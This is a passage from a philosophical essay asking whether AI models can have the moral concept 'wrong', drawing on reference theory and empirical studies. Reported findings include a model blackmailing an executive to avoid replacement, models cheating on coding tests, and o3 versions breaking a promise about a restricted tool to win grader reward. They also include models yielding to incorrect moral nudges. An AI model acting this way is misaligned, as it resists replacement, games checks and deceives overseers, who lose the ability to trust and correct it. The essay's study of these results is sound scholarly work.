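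Suppose an assistant's training rewarded it for repairing a program only if the program then ran. Its job required more than plausible text, so by Butlin's standard it resembles the medical chatbot, at least when it deals with programs. Other kinds of feedback give less reason to think so. A rater who can't check a diagnosis may give a high score to one that only sounds convincing, and an assistant trained on such scores would need information about what convinces raters more than information about diseases. But raters often know the right answer, so their scores usually depend partly on the facts. Assistants therefore probably meet Butlin's standard on subjects where somebody checked their answers against the facts, and less clearly on others.

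Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the important question is whether a model's representations connect with things in the world, but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested in 2024 that a model's words may refer to things because of where those words came from. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, describes their example of Luke, who knows nothing about Peano except what he read in a one-sentence article, that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this. But when Luke repeats it, he is still talking about Peano, because he got the name from people who used it for Peano. The words that go into a language model also have such histories, so perhaps the words that come out keep their reference.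 Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about enriched uranium, which most people can talk about without ever having been near it.

If this is right, even GPT-3 could produce a sentence about Peano, but it wouldn't follow that it had the concept of Peano. A photocopier can likewise produce a copy of *Silent Spring*, which is about pesticides, without having any thoughts about pesticides. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that the reverse is also possible, since a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech means nothing. The argument about moral concepts concerns what a machine can think, so it requires the machine to meet something like Butlin's conditions as well as to produce words that refer.

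Ostertag doubts that a word's history is enough even for reference. The history of "water" may explain why it refers to H2O here and not to the XYZ of Twin Earth. But oxygen, as a component of water, has been part of that history too, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, so something besides the history must settle what the word refers to. This is a good objection to a theory of how people's words came to refer to things. It is less clear that a model can't inherit a reference people have already settled, unless inheriting one also takes more than history. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would stop a model's words from referring if the model had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he has doubts about both conditions.

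In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reject Mandelkern and Linzen's externalist starting point and reply from internalism, the view that meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, take externalism further and deny that reference always requires intentions. They think philosophers have mistaken some peculiarities of human communication for essential features of it. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that classifies a mortgage applicant called Lucie as high risk. SmartCredit has never intended to refer to anything, but its programmers trained it on old cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk" and rewarded it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training connects its output with the property of being high risk, as a baptism connects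 a name with a baby. SmartCredit can also refer to Lucie, because she is the main source of the information in its file on her, even if some of that information is false.

### The intention to defer

Saul Kripke, whose theory of names these externalists draw on, thought that passing on a name requires an intention. If a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't using it to refer to the emperor. To do that, he must intend to use the name as the people he heard it from did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since many speakers couldn't tell you they had it. Perhaps speakers only have to intend to be part of a linguistic community, and Mandelkern and Linzen know of no clear argument that models can or can't intend this.

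Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think speakers need more specific intentions. Their argument is short:

1. Words that someone produces have a literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions and beliefs lie behind them.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the words that language models produce are meaningless.

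To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small furry animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and her listeners will naturally think she is talking about that. But what she said seems false, because she meant the animal. So her intention helps determine what her word means, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently.

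They allow that someone can use "bat" without knowing which kind of bat she is talking about. If Sita only overheard someone say that a bat was stuck in the window, she can report the remark, and the first speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They think such cases are rare among people. A language model might be in this position most of the time, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it lacks even Sita's intention to pass the remark on.

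This intention needn't be a conscious decision. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of equipment, and she means the animal if a thought containing the animal concept explains what she says. Luke likewise defers about "Peano" without having to decide to, because he acquired a concept from the article and uses the name to express it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models lack even these undemanding intentions. One is that a model gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about caves or cricket. But this is true only of the token's initial vector. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, models learn representations that depend on context, so the vector for "bat" changes as it passes through the network. It ends up different after "the umpire inspected his" than after "at dusk we saw our first".

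They also point out that networks of the same design can process brain scans or protein sequences, and infer that a network has nothing to indicate that its numbers stand for words. But a network trained on English differs from one trained on proteins, even if the two began alike. Human brain tissue is fairly versatile too, and nobody concludes from this that people can't tell they are hearing words.

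Their point about training was stronger when GPT-3 was new. They argue that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, and that the later stages only use more specialised data, sometimes with people deciding which continuation is correct. That describes training on examples of good answers fairly well. But when developers score a complete answer the model produced, there is no hidden token for it to predict. The training favours whatever earns a high score, which may include getting the facts right.

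Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would be identical to one trained on ours, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to what makes text intelligible. This argument shouldn't persuade a social externalist, because if Burge's two physically identical patients can have different concepts, identical networks might too.

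None of these replies shows that a model has the intentions in question, but together they turn the dispute about intentions largely into the earlier dispute about reference. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, a model intends to talk about the animal if it has an internal state that is about the animal and explains its output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified beliefs or intentions, but allows such words for carefully specified functional roles, and an intention of this undemanding kind is close to being such a role. So the second premise depends mostly on whether any of a model's states are about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that text alone can't make a model's states be about bats, while externalists think that text written by people who have seen bats can.

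Another objection to Cappelen and Dever's account is that many things leave traces that don't represent them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that if a famous boxer were the main source of what a model has absorbed about the name "Muhammad", the model might refer to the boxer while telling some other Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the second man's financial records have their own main source, just as Lucie's do. But they would still need to explain what makes those records information for the model and not just something that affects it.

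It may be easier to show that an assistant is willing to accept correction than that it has intentions. If a patient explains that the mark on her arm is marker pen, an assistant can stop calling it a tattoo for the rest of the conversation. The correction probably won't carry over to the next conversation unless the assistant has a separate memory or its developers retrain it. This matters less than it seems, since Bert was thinking about arthritis before anyone corrected him. Accepting every correction, even the silly ones, would be a bigger problem, because deferring to people who know better requires some ability to tell who they are.

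If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, they still have to explain why assistants are so useful. They think people treat an assistant's words as though a competent speaker had produced them, and often learn something by doing so. Mallory had proposed a similar view, comparing a chatbot's output to cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story. A person can enjoy the story without believing the rock wrote it, and she can learn from a chatbot much as she learns from a measuring instrument. On this view, the woman who read the diary may learn something about how people regard such behaviour, but the assistant hasn't judged her.

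### Concepts that connect with other mental systems

Even if a model's states are about things in the world, they may not be concepts of the kind people have. Shea (2022) argued in *Concepts as Plug & Play Devices* that a concept gives a thinker access to a large store of information, often by letting her run a simulation. Fisher's *Distinctively Human* gives the example of someone deciding whether to plant lavender by her front door. She can reason that it grows well in sun, but she can also picture it there, imagine the bees and perhaps feel a little nostalgic. Her concept of lavender connects abstract reasoning with systems for sight, smell, movement and feeling.

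Fisher concludes that language models fail this test for having concepts, because they can't see, smell or pick lavender and so can't simulate doing so. She adds that they seem to have no stored knowledge of lavender to consult, and just produce likely text that happens to express facts about it. Her claim about stored knowledge is debatable, because a model can produce such text reliably only if training left something in the network that makes it likely to state those facts.

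In his reply, part of a *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that current chatbots don't think in this flexible way, but he doesn't conclude that they lack concepts. He suggests that even the first point needs qualifying, since a model that has learned how similar the colours are to one another may have something like a special system for simulating colour. He thinks "concept" can have several useful definitions. A demanding one would require everything that makes human thinking so powerful, including working memory and control over attention. A less demanding one would require only the ability to combine representations freely, and would include young children and some machines. Language models arguably meet this second definition, since *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which they learned logical concepts and combined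 them into new rules.

Deference could give a model concepts in Shea's less demanding sense, but it can't supply the missing connections. Shea also thinks it is unclear whether models have evaluative representations, "much less affective responses". The affectless judge lacks affective responses too, but she can picture the sister finding her diary open on the bed. Similarly, a blind woman's concept of red doesn't connect with colour vision, but her concept of a tomato connects with taste, touch and smell. A model trained only on text may have to rely on people for "diary", "sister" and "upset" as well as "wrong". Deference is still possible, but the model is a more extreme case than any of the people whose moral concepts are in doubt.

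### From "Peano" and "headache" to "wrong"

These arguments are about names, illnesses and credit risks, so extending them to moral words is an inference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument carries over unchanged, because it doesn't depend on what kind of thing a word refers to. "Wrong" is also ambiguous in the way "bat" is, since people speak of the wrong key as well as of wrong acts. Context is usually enough to distinguish these senses, but it may not be enough to determine whether a speaker is using "wrong" in inverted commas. That seems to depend on her intentions.

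What else a person says and does usually shows whether they really think an act was wrong. If they do, they will usually think it would still have been wrong if everyone had approved of it. Researchers can ask a model whether it would have been, but the model's answer would be weaker evidence than a person's because the model was trained on so many people's answers to similar questions.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends more on what moral words refer to. If moral realism is true and "wrong" refers to a property, a model could inherit that reference from the text, as it might inherit the reference of "elm". But Ostertag's problem about oxygen becomes harder. Wrong acts often cause pain, break rules and make people angry, so the word's history leads back to all of these as well as to wrongness. Nobody can isolate wrongness from them the way a chemist can separate oxygen from water.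 People must still have some way of referring to wrongness, and a model would need to inherit that reference.

If Sinclair is right that moral concepts refer to no real property, there is no reference for the model, or anyone else, to inherit. The model could at most take over the word's role in reasoning and action. Some philosophers argue that models can mean "and" in this way, since it seems to need only the right pattern of inference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit that gives an output only when both of its inputs are on follows the same pattern, yet has no concept of conjunction. The pattern amounts to "and" only if it joins thoughts. The same reply would apply to "wrong". A model that regularly declines to do what it calls wrong has part of the word's practical role, but this would give it the concept only if its other states already had meaning.

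Butlin's tracking route is the hardest of his three to extend to "wrong". Patients are nearly always right about whether they have a headache, so a chatbot that relies on their reports will track headaches. Nobody has that authority about wrongness. If something in the assistant became active whenever users called an act wrong, it would track what users call wrong, which is inverted-commas use again. The other two routes avoid this difficulty, because a person can accept correction about "wrong", or recognize when someone contradicts her about it, without being able to detect wrong acts reliably.

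Butlin's point about function raises a similar doubt. The medical chatbot fails if it misses a case of shingles, even if the patient goes away happy. An assistant's moral answers may have earned high scores mainly because raters agreed with them. If so, the assistant needed to represent what raters think is wrong rather than what is wrong, just as GPT-3 only needed to represent what people write about kings. We would also expect it to repeat common moral mistakes. This seems the best reason to doubt that assistants have the concept of wrongness, and it would apply even to an assistant that had the concept of a headache. The doubt is less serious if raters also reward good reasons. A rater might think that reading a diary is harmless and then change her mind because of the assistant's answer. Training on such ratings would favour answers that respond to moral considerations and not only to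 moral opinions.

Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit example is the closest model for a word learned from labelled examples. They ask what happens if a programmer mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". If SmartCredit's output refers to the property that the labelled cases share, it refers to being either high risk or one of those three people. If it refers to the property the programmer meant to pick out, it refers to being high risk. The first option would be much worse for "wrong" if the raters disagreed about morality, since the acts they labelled might share nothing except that a rater objected to them. On the second option, the assistant's word could refer to wrongness because the raters were trying to label wrongness. This would be a form of deference that depends only on other people's intentions.

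Labelling invented cases is less of a problem for "wrong" than for "high risk". There is no fact about whether an imaginary borrower would have repaid his loan, unless the programmer decides it. But a story about a woman who reads her sister's diary out of boredom may contain everything a rater needs to judge whether she acted wrongly. The rater's label can therefore be correct or incorrect even though the woman doesn't exist.

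Cappelen and Dever also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It might have become better at detecting cancer than its makers, found a more medically useful category, or started tracking nothing of interest. Doctors could probably work out which of these had happened. If an assistant started calling many ordinary things wrong, such as eating meat or taking holiday flights, people would find it much harder to agree on whether it had learned something about morality or was now using "wrong" to mean something else.

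The risk of changing the subject is greater if other models do the scoring. A model that scores moral answers learned "wrong" from people, so a model trained on its scores is still more like someone whose grandparents felt guilt and anger than like a member of the town in which everyone defers. But if each new model learns mainly from the scores of the one before, and people stop checking, small changes in how the models use the word could add up without anyone to correct them, as happened with "Madagascar".

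## What grasp of moral concepts language models show

Even if a language model's word "wrong" refers to wrongness, the model may grasp the concept poorly or very well. An assistant that tells a woman she was wrong to read her sister's diary may only be matching a verdict that is common in its training text, or it may be responding to the sister's privacy in a way that would carry over to cases nobody has written about. A sentimentalist will also ask whether anything inside the model plays the role that guilt and anger play in people.

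A test that only checks whether an answer is acceptable can't distinguish a model that responds to moral considerations from one that merely matches acceptable answers. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, define moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains their "facsimile problem" as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and her co-authors recommend adversarial tests as well as tests meant to confirm competence.

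Competence in this sense is close to what Hills calls moral understanding. Eleanor had the concept of wrongness but lacked moral understanding about eating meat. Similarly, a model could do badly on tests of competence and still have the concept by deference. If it does well, it relies less on deference to have the concept.

### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests give models stories in which the moral features already stand out. They propose scoring whether a model can identify those features, weigh them, say what reasons they provide, reach a coherent judgment and notice when it needs more information. Testing whether a model notices missing information seems an especially good way to detect imitation. If a man asks whether it was wrong to take his neighbour's ladder, a competent judge will want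 to know whether the neighbour had agreed, but a model that has only learned to imitate verdicts may give one without asking.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which eight models had to pick out the moral features of situations containing irrelevant material. This material changed how many features the models listed more than it changed which ones they listed. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models weren't relying on the lack of irrelevant detail in the usual stories.

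This is only a limited test of projection, though, because the considerations were presumably familiar. A harder test would use an invented concept like the hill farmers' "velm". Researchers could give a model the rulings on springs, lambs and babies, and then ask about insuring barley against hail. The answer could not have been in the model's training data, but the model could still draw on what that data contained about real religions, much as the anthropologist drew on her own experience of gratitude and insolence.

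### How models sort moral violations

Other researchers look inside the models, where a list of numbers represents each text. They treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If stories about betrayal have a different average position from other stories, the difference between the two averages gives a direction in that space. Researchers can then measure how far along this direction a new text lies.

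Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models from four families. They used short descriptions of violations, sorted by the moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), to find a direction for each concern. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns, but withheld the labels. The models' internal sorting of the posts agreed with the human labels. When the researchers steered a model by pushing its internal state along one of the directions, its answers about that concern shifted predictably, so the model was using the directions to produce its answers.

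Yu and colleagues conclude that models have a structured set of moral concepts and aren't just mimicking moral language, but their evidence supports something weaker. Their directions distinguish one kind of violation from another, or from breaches of convention, but not wrong acts from innocent ones. A librarian could sort novels under "betrayal" and "cruelty" as reliably as anyone without minding either. The closest human parallel is Marmor's colour wheel, since students who had never seen colour also knew how the colours were related. The models' moral structure was already there before developers trained them to be assistants, so they too learned it from text.

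The details of this structure are less certain. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care and fairness will group together, apart from loyalty, authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) added liberty as a sixth category and found no evidence of this grouping. But there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The study did find that the directions for the six categories overlap more than those for comparable non-moral concepts, which suggests that models represent them as a group of related concepts. When two moral concerns conflicted in a dilemma, the direction for the dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for the two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. This is some evidence that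 models do more than add the two concerns together.

These studies also bear on the moral/conventional distinction. Yu and colleagues took their control cases from Turiel's work and looked for moral features by comparing moral violations with breaches of social norms described in the same format. They found such features, so the models distinguish the two in some way. But Turiel asked children whether hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. A model might represent hitting and wearing pyjamas to school as different topics without treating only the wrongness of hitting as independent of permission. Asking a model Turiel's questions wouldn't settle much either, because psychologists have published the stories and the expected answers for decades.

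*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, also with 14 models. The test replaces the output of particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, to see which replacements change a moral answer. It then checks whether those heads matter more for moral questions than for questions of the same form about other norms, and whether the difference depends on a moral word in the prompt. If the same heads handled both kinds of question, the model could still have the concept of wrongness, since people don't seem to have a separate faculty of moral judgment either. Dependence on the moral word would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the model was responding to vocabulary.

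### Adding an emotion to the story

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) found that a single emotion word can change a model's verdict. In one of their stories, the narrator buys a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They used GPT-5.1 to write two more versions, one in which the narrator buys the puppy "feeling joy" and one in which the narrator buys it "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

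Saim and Jiang used 4,678 such situations, all morally contested, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in the small model Qwen-3-8B, whose average rating rose by 1.21 points or fell by 1.15, depending on the emotion. Ratings from the larger models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less, and human raters showed no such pattern.

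Another set of stories compared claims that differ only in the reason given. For example, you can reasonably expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. In up to 20% of cases, adding the same emotion to both claims raised the unreasonable claim's rating above the reasonable one's. In those cases the facsimile problem looks real. If the word "proudly" affects a verdict more than the difference between an anniversary and an affair does, the verdict isn't based on the relevant considerations.

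Emotions can be morally relevant, which may explain some of the changes. A father who cuts off his daughter's internet out of anger acts differently from one who does it out of fear for her, and "out of" was one of the phrases that Saim and Jiang used. But the people who read such sentences didn't show the same overall pattern. Remorse was an exception among the negative emotions, since it made the models rate acts as *more* acceptable. Perhaps credit for the narrator's being sorry carried over into the models' ratings of the act, though most people would say that being sorry for something doesn't make it any less wrong.

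None of this shows that the models had emotions. Saim and Jiang changed how the person in the story felt, whereas Prinz changed how the people judging felt by giving them a bitter drink. To repeat Prinz's experiment with a language model, one would have to change something inside the model.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived vectors for 171 emotion words from the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. The words included "guilty", "remorseful", "indignant", "resentful" and "disgusted". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without naming it. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average for all the emotions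 to get that emotion's vector.

The vectors respond to what a text means, not just its vocabulary. When a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol for his pain, the "terrified" vector is more active if the dose is 8,000 milligrams than if it is 1,000. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes another search for emotion mechanisms in language models, also using texts without emotion words.

The vectors also affect what the model does. In one test, the model plays an assistant that learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. When the researchers steered it towards "desperate", this rose to 72%, and when they steered it towards "calm", it fell to zero. On programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated about 5% of the time at the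 weakest setting of the "desperate" vector and about 70% at the strongest. Its written reasoning didn't always sound desperate when it cheated, so the vector was changing more than its tone.

Anger, unlike desperation, can be a moral emotion. In one conversation, a user asked how to increase play among young, poorer customers who were already spending heavily on a game of chance. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms this would do, and less active once it had refused. We would expect this pattern if the vector served some of the functions of indignation. But it is only a correlation, since the steering experiments didn't test whether the model would have agreed to help without the vector. The evidence for nervousness is causal, because suppressing that vector made the model commit blackmail more often and express fewer moral reservations about it.

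### Representing guilt and having it

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same emotion vectors for the user, for itself and for characters in stories. For example, when a user wrote that she had forgotten her mother's birthday and felt terrible about it, her message activated the model's "guilty" vector, although the guilt it represented was the user's. Representing an emotion is thinking about it, and a thinker can do that without having the emotion, as a novelist can think hard about a murderer's guilt without feeling guilty herself.

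The vectors also don't last as long as most emotions. Someone who has just received terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful sentence. Claude's vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words, although the model can use information from earlier in the conversation. The researchers conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these affect its behaviour, but they do not claim that it feels anything.

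Representing guilt could still help a model grasp "wrong", if judging an act wrong means judging that guilt would be fitting. The model seems to grasp much of the concept of guilt, since it recognises situations in which people feel guilty and its emotion vectors are arranged roughly as people arrange emotions, by how pleasant and intense they are.

A sentimentalist could define guilt by its function, as the state that normally arises when someone believes she has wronged another person, and that makes her dwell on it, own up and try to make amends. Whether a model's state counts as guilt would then depend on what it does when the model itself has acted badly. It could count even though the same vector also represents other people's guilt. After his stroke, NK both felt less disgust and had trouble recognising it in others, which suggests that people also use some of the same brain mechanisms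 to feel disgust and to recognise it.

On this definition, Claude may have some affect. Its "desperate" vector becomes active when its own attempts at a task fail, and makes it more likely to cut corners, which is a fair part of what desperation does in people. To test for anything like guilt, researchers could let an assistant delete a user's file by mistake and then discover what it had done. They could check whether the "guilty" vector became active, and whether suppressing that vector made the assistant less likely to confess. If both were so, the assistant would have less need of deference than a judge with no such state.

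Prinz could not accept this, because he thinks emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, define emotions by function and don't require a body or conscious feeling. But they think the evidence that Claude has emotions falls short. On their view, an emotion involves interpreting a situation and then reorganising how the whole system deals with it, and the study gives only partial evidence of the interpreting.

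One of their objections is that Claude's vectors are too consistent, since brain research suggests that the neural signature of fear varies between people and occasions. This objection seems weak from people who define emotions by function, because a state could play the role of fear whether or not its internal pattern varied. Averaging over 1,200 stories would also hide much of the variation.

A better objection is that fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up her decisions and keeps doing so for a while, whereas an emotion vector in Claude only changes what the model is likely to write, as any other feature of the context does. But researchers could test some of this. Which parts of the earlier text a model draws on depends on its internal state, so they could measure whether the "afraid" vector narrows the range. There is already a hint of a lasting effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues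 suppressed the "calm" vector, the model's reasoning stayed frantic for many sentences. However, they steered the model continuously, so this doesn't show that it would have stayed in that state by itself.

### Whether competence needs character

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that models have emotions in a limited functional sense but denies that this gives them character, a stable organisation of dispositions to feel and act. Zare argues that character requires something to matter to the system's own survival or ability to act. A robot can't ignore an empty battery the way a model can ignore a written low-battery warning. The system's past must also shape what it now feels and values, and it needs a self-model that makes this past its own. Without these, Zare argues, a model can write convincingly about shame without being changed by the experience. Zare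 also cites evidence that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, urge caution on more general grounds. A model may behave as if it had goals and responded to people, but whether it is morally competent is, in their view, a separate question.

Zare's requirements are plausible for guilt, which is about one's own actions. An assistant that retains nothing between conversations can't feel guilty tomorrow about what it did today. But the requirements would be too strict for having the concept of wrongness. A man with severe amnesia may forget whom he has insulted and still see that the insult was wrong when someone tells him about it. Zare is describing what a good or bad agent would have to be like, as Howell was when he criticised people who get their morals from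 an app. Instability could affect the concept only in an extreme case, such as an assistant whose verdict on the diary changed every few minutes for no reason. It would then be hard to say which standard it meant by "wrong".

Models seem to have something like the motivation that internalists require. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. "Help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" was rated 583, while "be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2,465. Emotion vectors had some influence on these preferences. On average, steering with the "hostile" vector lowered an activity's rating by 303 points, and steering with "blissful" raised it by 212. But choosing between descriptions is much easier than resisting temptation, and a preference against fraud could also come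 from a readiness to do whatever training rewards.

### Speakers or graders?

To have the concept of wrongness by deference, a model must accept correction from people who understand the concept. Assistants readily accept correction, but they may accept it from anyone. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports how nine models responded to nudges towards a different answer. On factual questions, they followed 40.2% of nudges towards the answer the test counted as correct and 31.8% of nudges away from it. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. More capable models distinguished better between the two kinds of nudge on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

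Some of the moral questions may have had no clearly correct answer, which would give the models less basis for judging. The nudges also concerned verdicts, not the meaning of "wrong". Still, a model that can't tell a good moral correction from a bad one isn't clearly deferring to competent speakers.

Training raises a more serious doubt, because the grader that scores a model's answers may reward something other than what users or developers want. When the grader rewards what they want, the model's behaviour doesn't show whether it is trying to earn reward or to satisfy them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on documents in which the grader's rewards conflicted with what the developer wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which didn't include safety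 training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. The documents for one copy implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and those for the other implied the reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish its programming task without one. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes a simpler case in which a late version was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray line about a grader rewarding even ones, and answered 4.

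These results come from programming tasks and an old model without safety training, so they don't show how much today's assistants behave this way. Newer models do show signs of being aware of their graders. Højmark and colleagues mention that Anthropic detected such signs in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8.

Pleasing a grader is different from deferring to one. Bert gives up his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh because he thinks the doctor knows what arthritis is. If he learned that she had read from a misprinted dictionary, he would want to look the word up again. A pupil who only wants a good mark will write what the examiner believes even after learning that the examiner is mistaken. If a model uses "wrong" the way the pupil uses his words, the word means something like "what my grader calls wrong". This is another kind of inverted-commas use,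 and a worse one, since the grader may not be a competent speaker.

But Højmark and colleagues measured the model's behavior rather than what it meant by its words. Its reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict between keeping the promise and earning the reward. A clerk who breaks a promise to get his bonus still knows what a promise is, and may know that breaking it is wrong. The late version of o3 may have been in a similar position, closer to Patrick, who couldn't be bothered to help, than to someone without moral concepts. Evidence from inside the models also supports this reading. Yu and colleagues found the moral directions in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and Sofroniew and colleagues think most of Claude's emotion vectors came from the same early stage. At that stage, the models learned from text written mostly by competent speakers. Later training with graders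 may have changed what the models do with the words more than what the words mean.

The same method could test how a model uses the word "wrong". Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents implying that graders count some invented practice as wrong while thoughtful people see no harm in it, and train another copy on the reverse. They could then ask both copies about the practice when nothing suggested that the answers would be graded. If a copy called the practice wrong because graders did, and kept doing so after hearing good reasons not to, it would not be deferring to competent speakers. If it said instead that graders would mark the practice as wrong but that it wasn't, it would still be using the word as other people do, even if it then did what the graders wanted.
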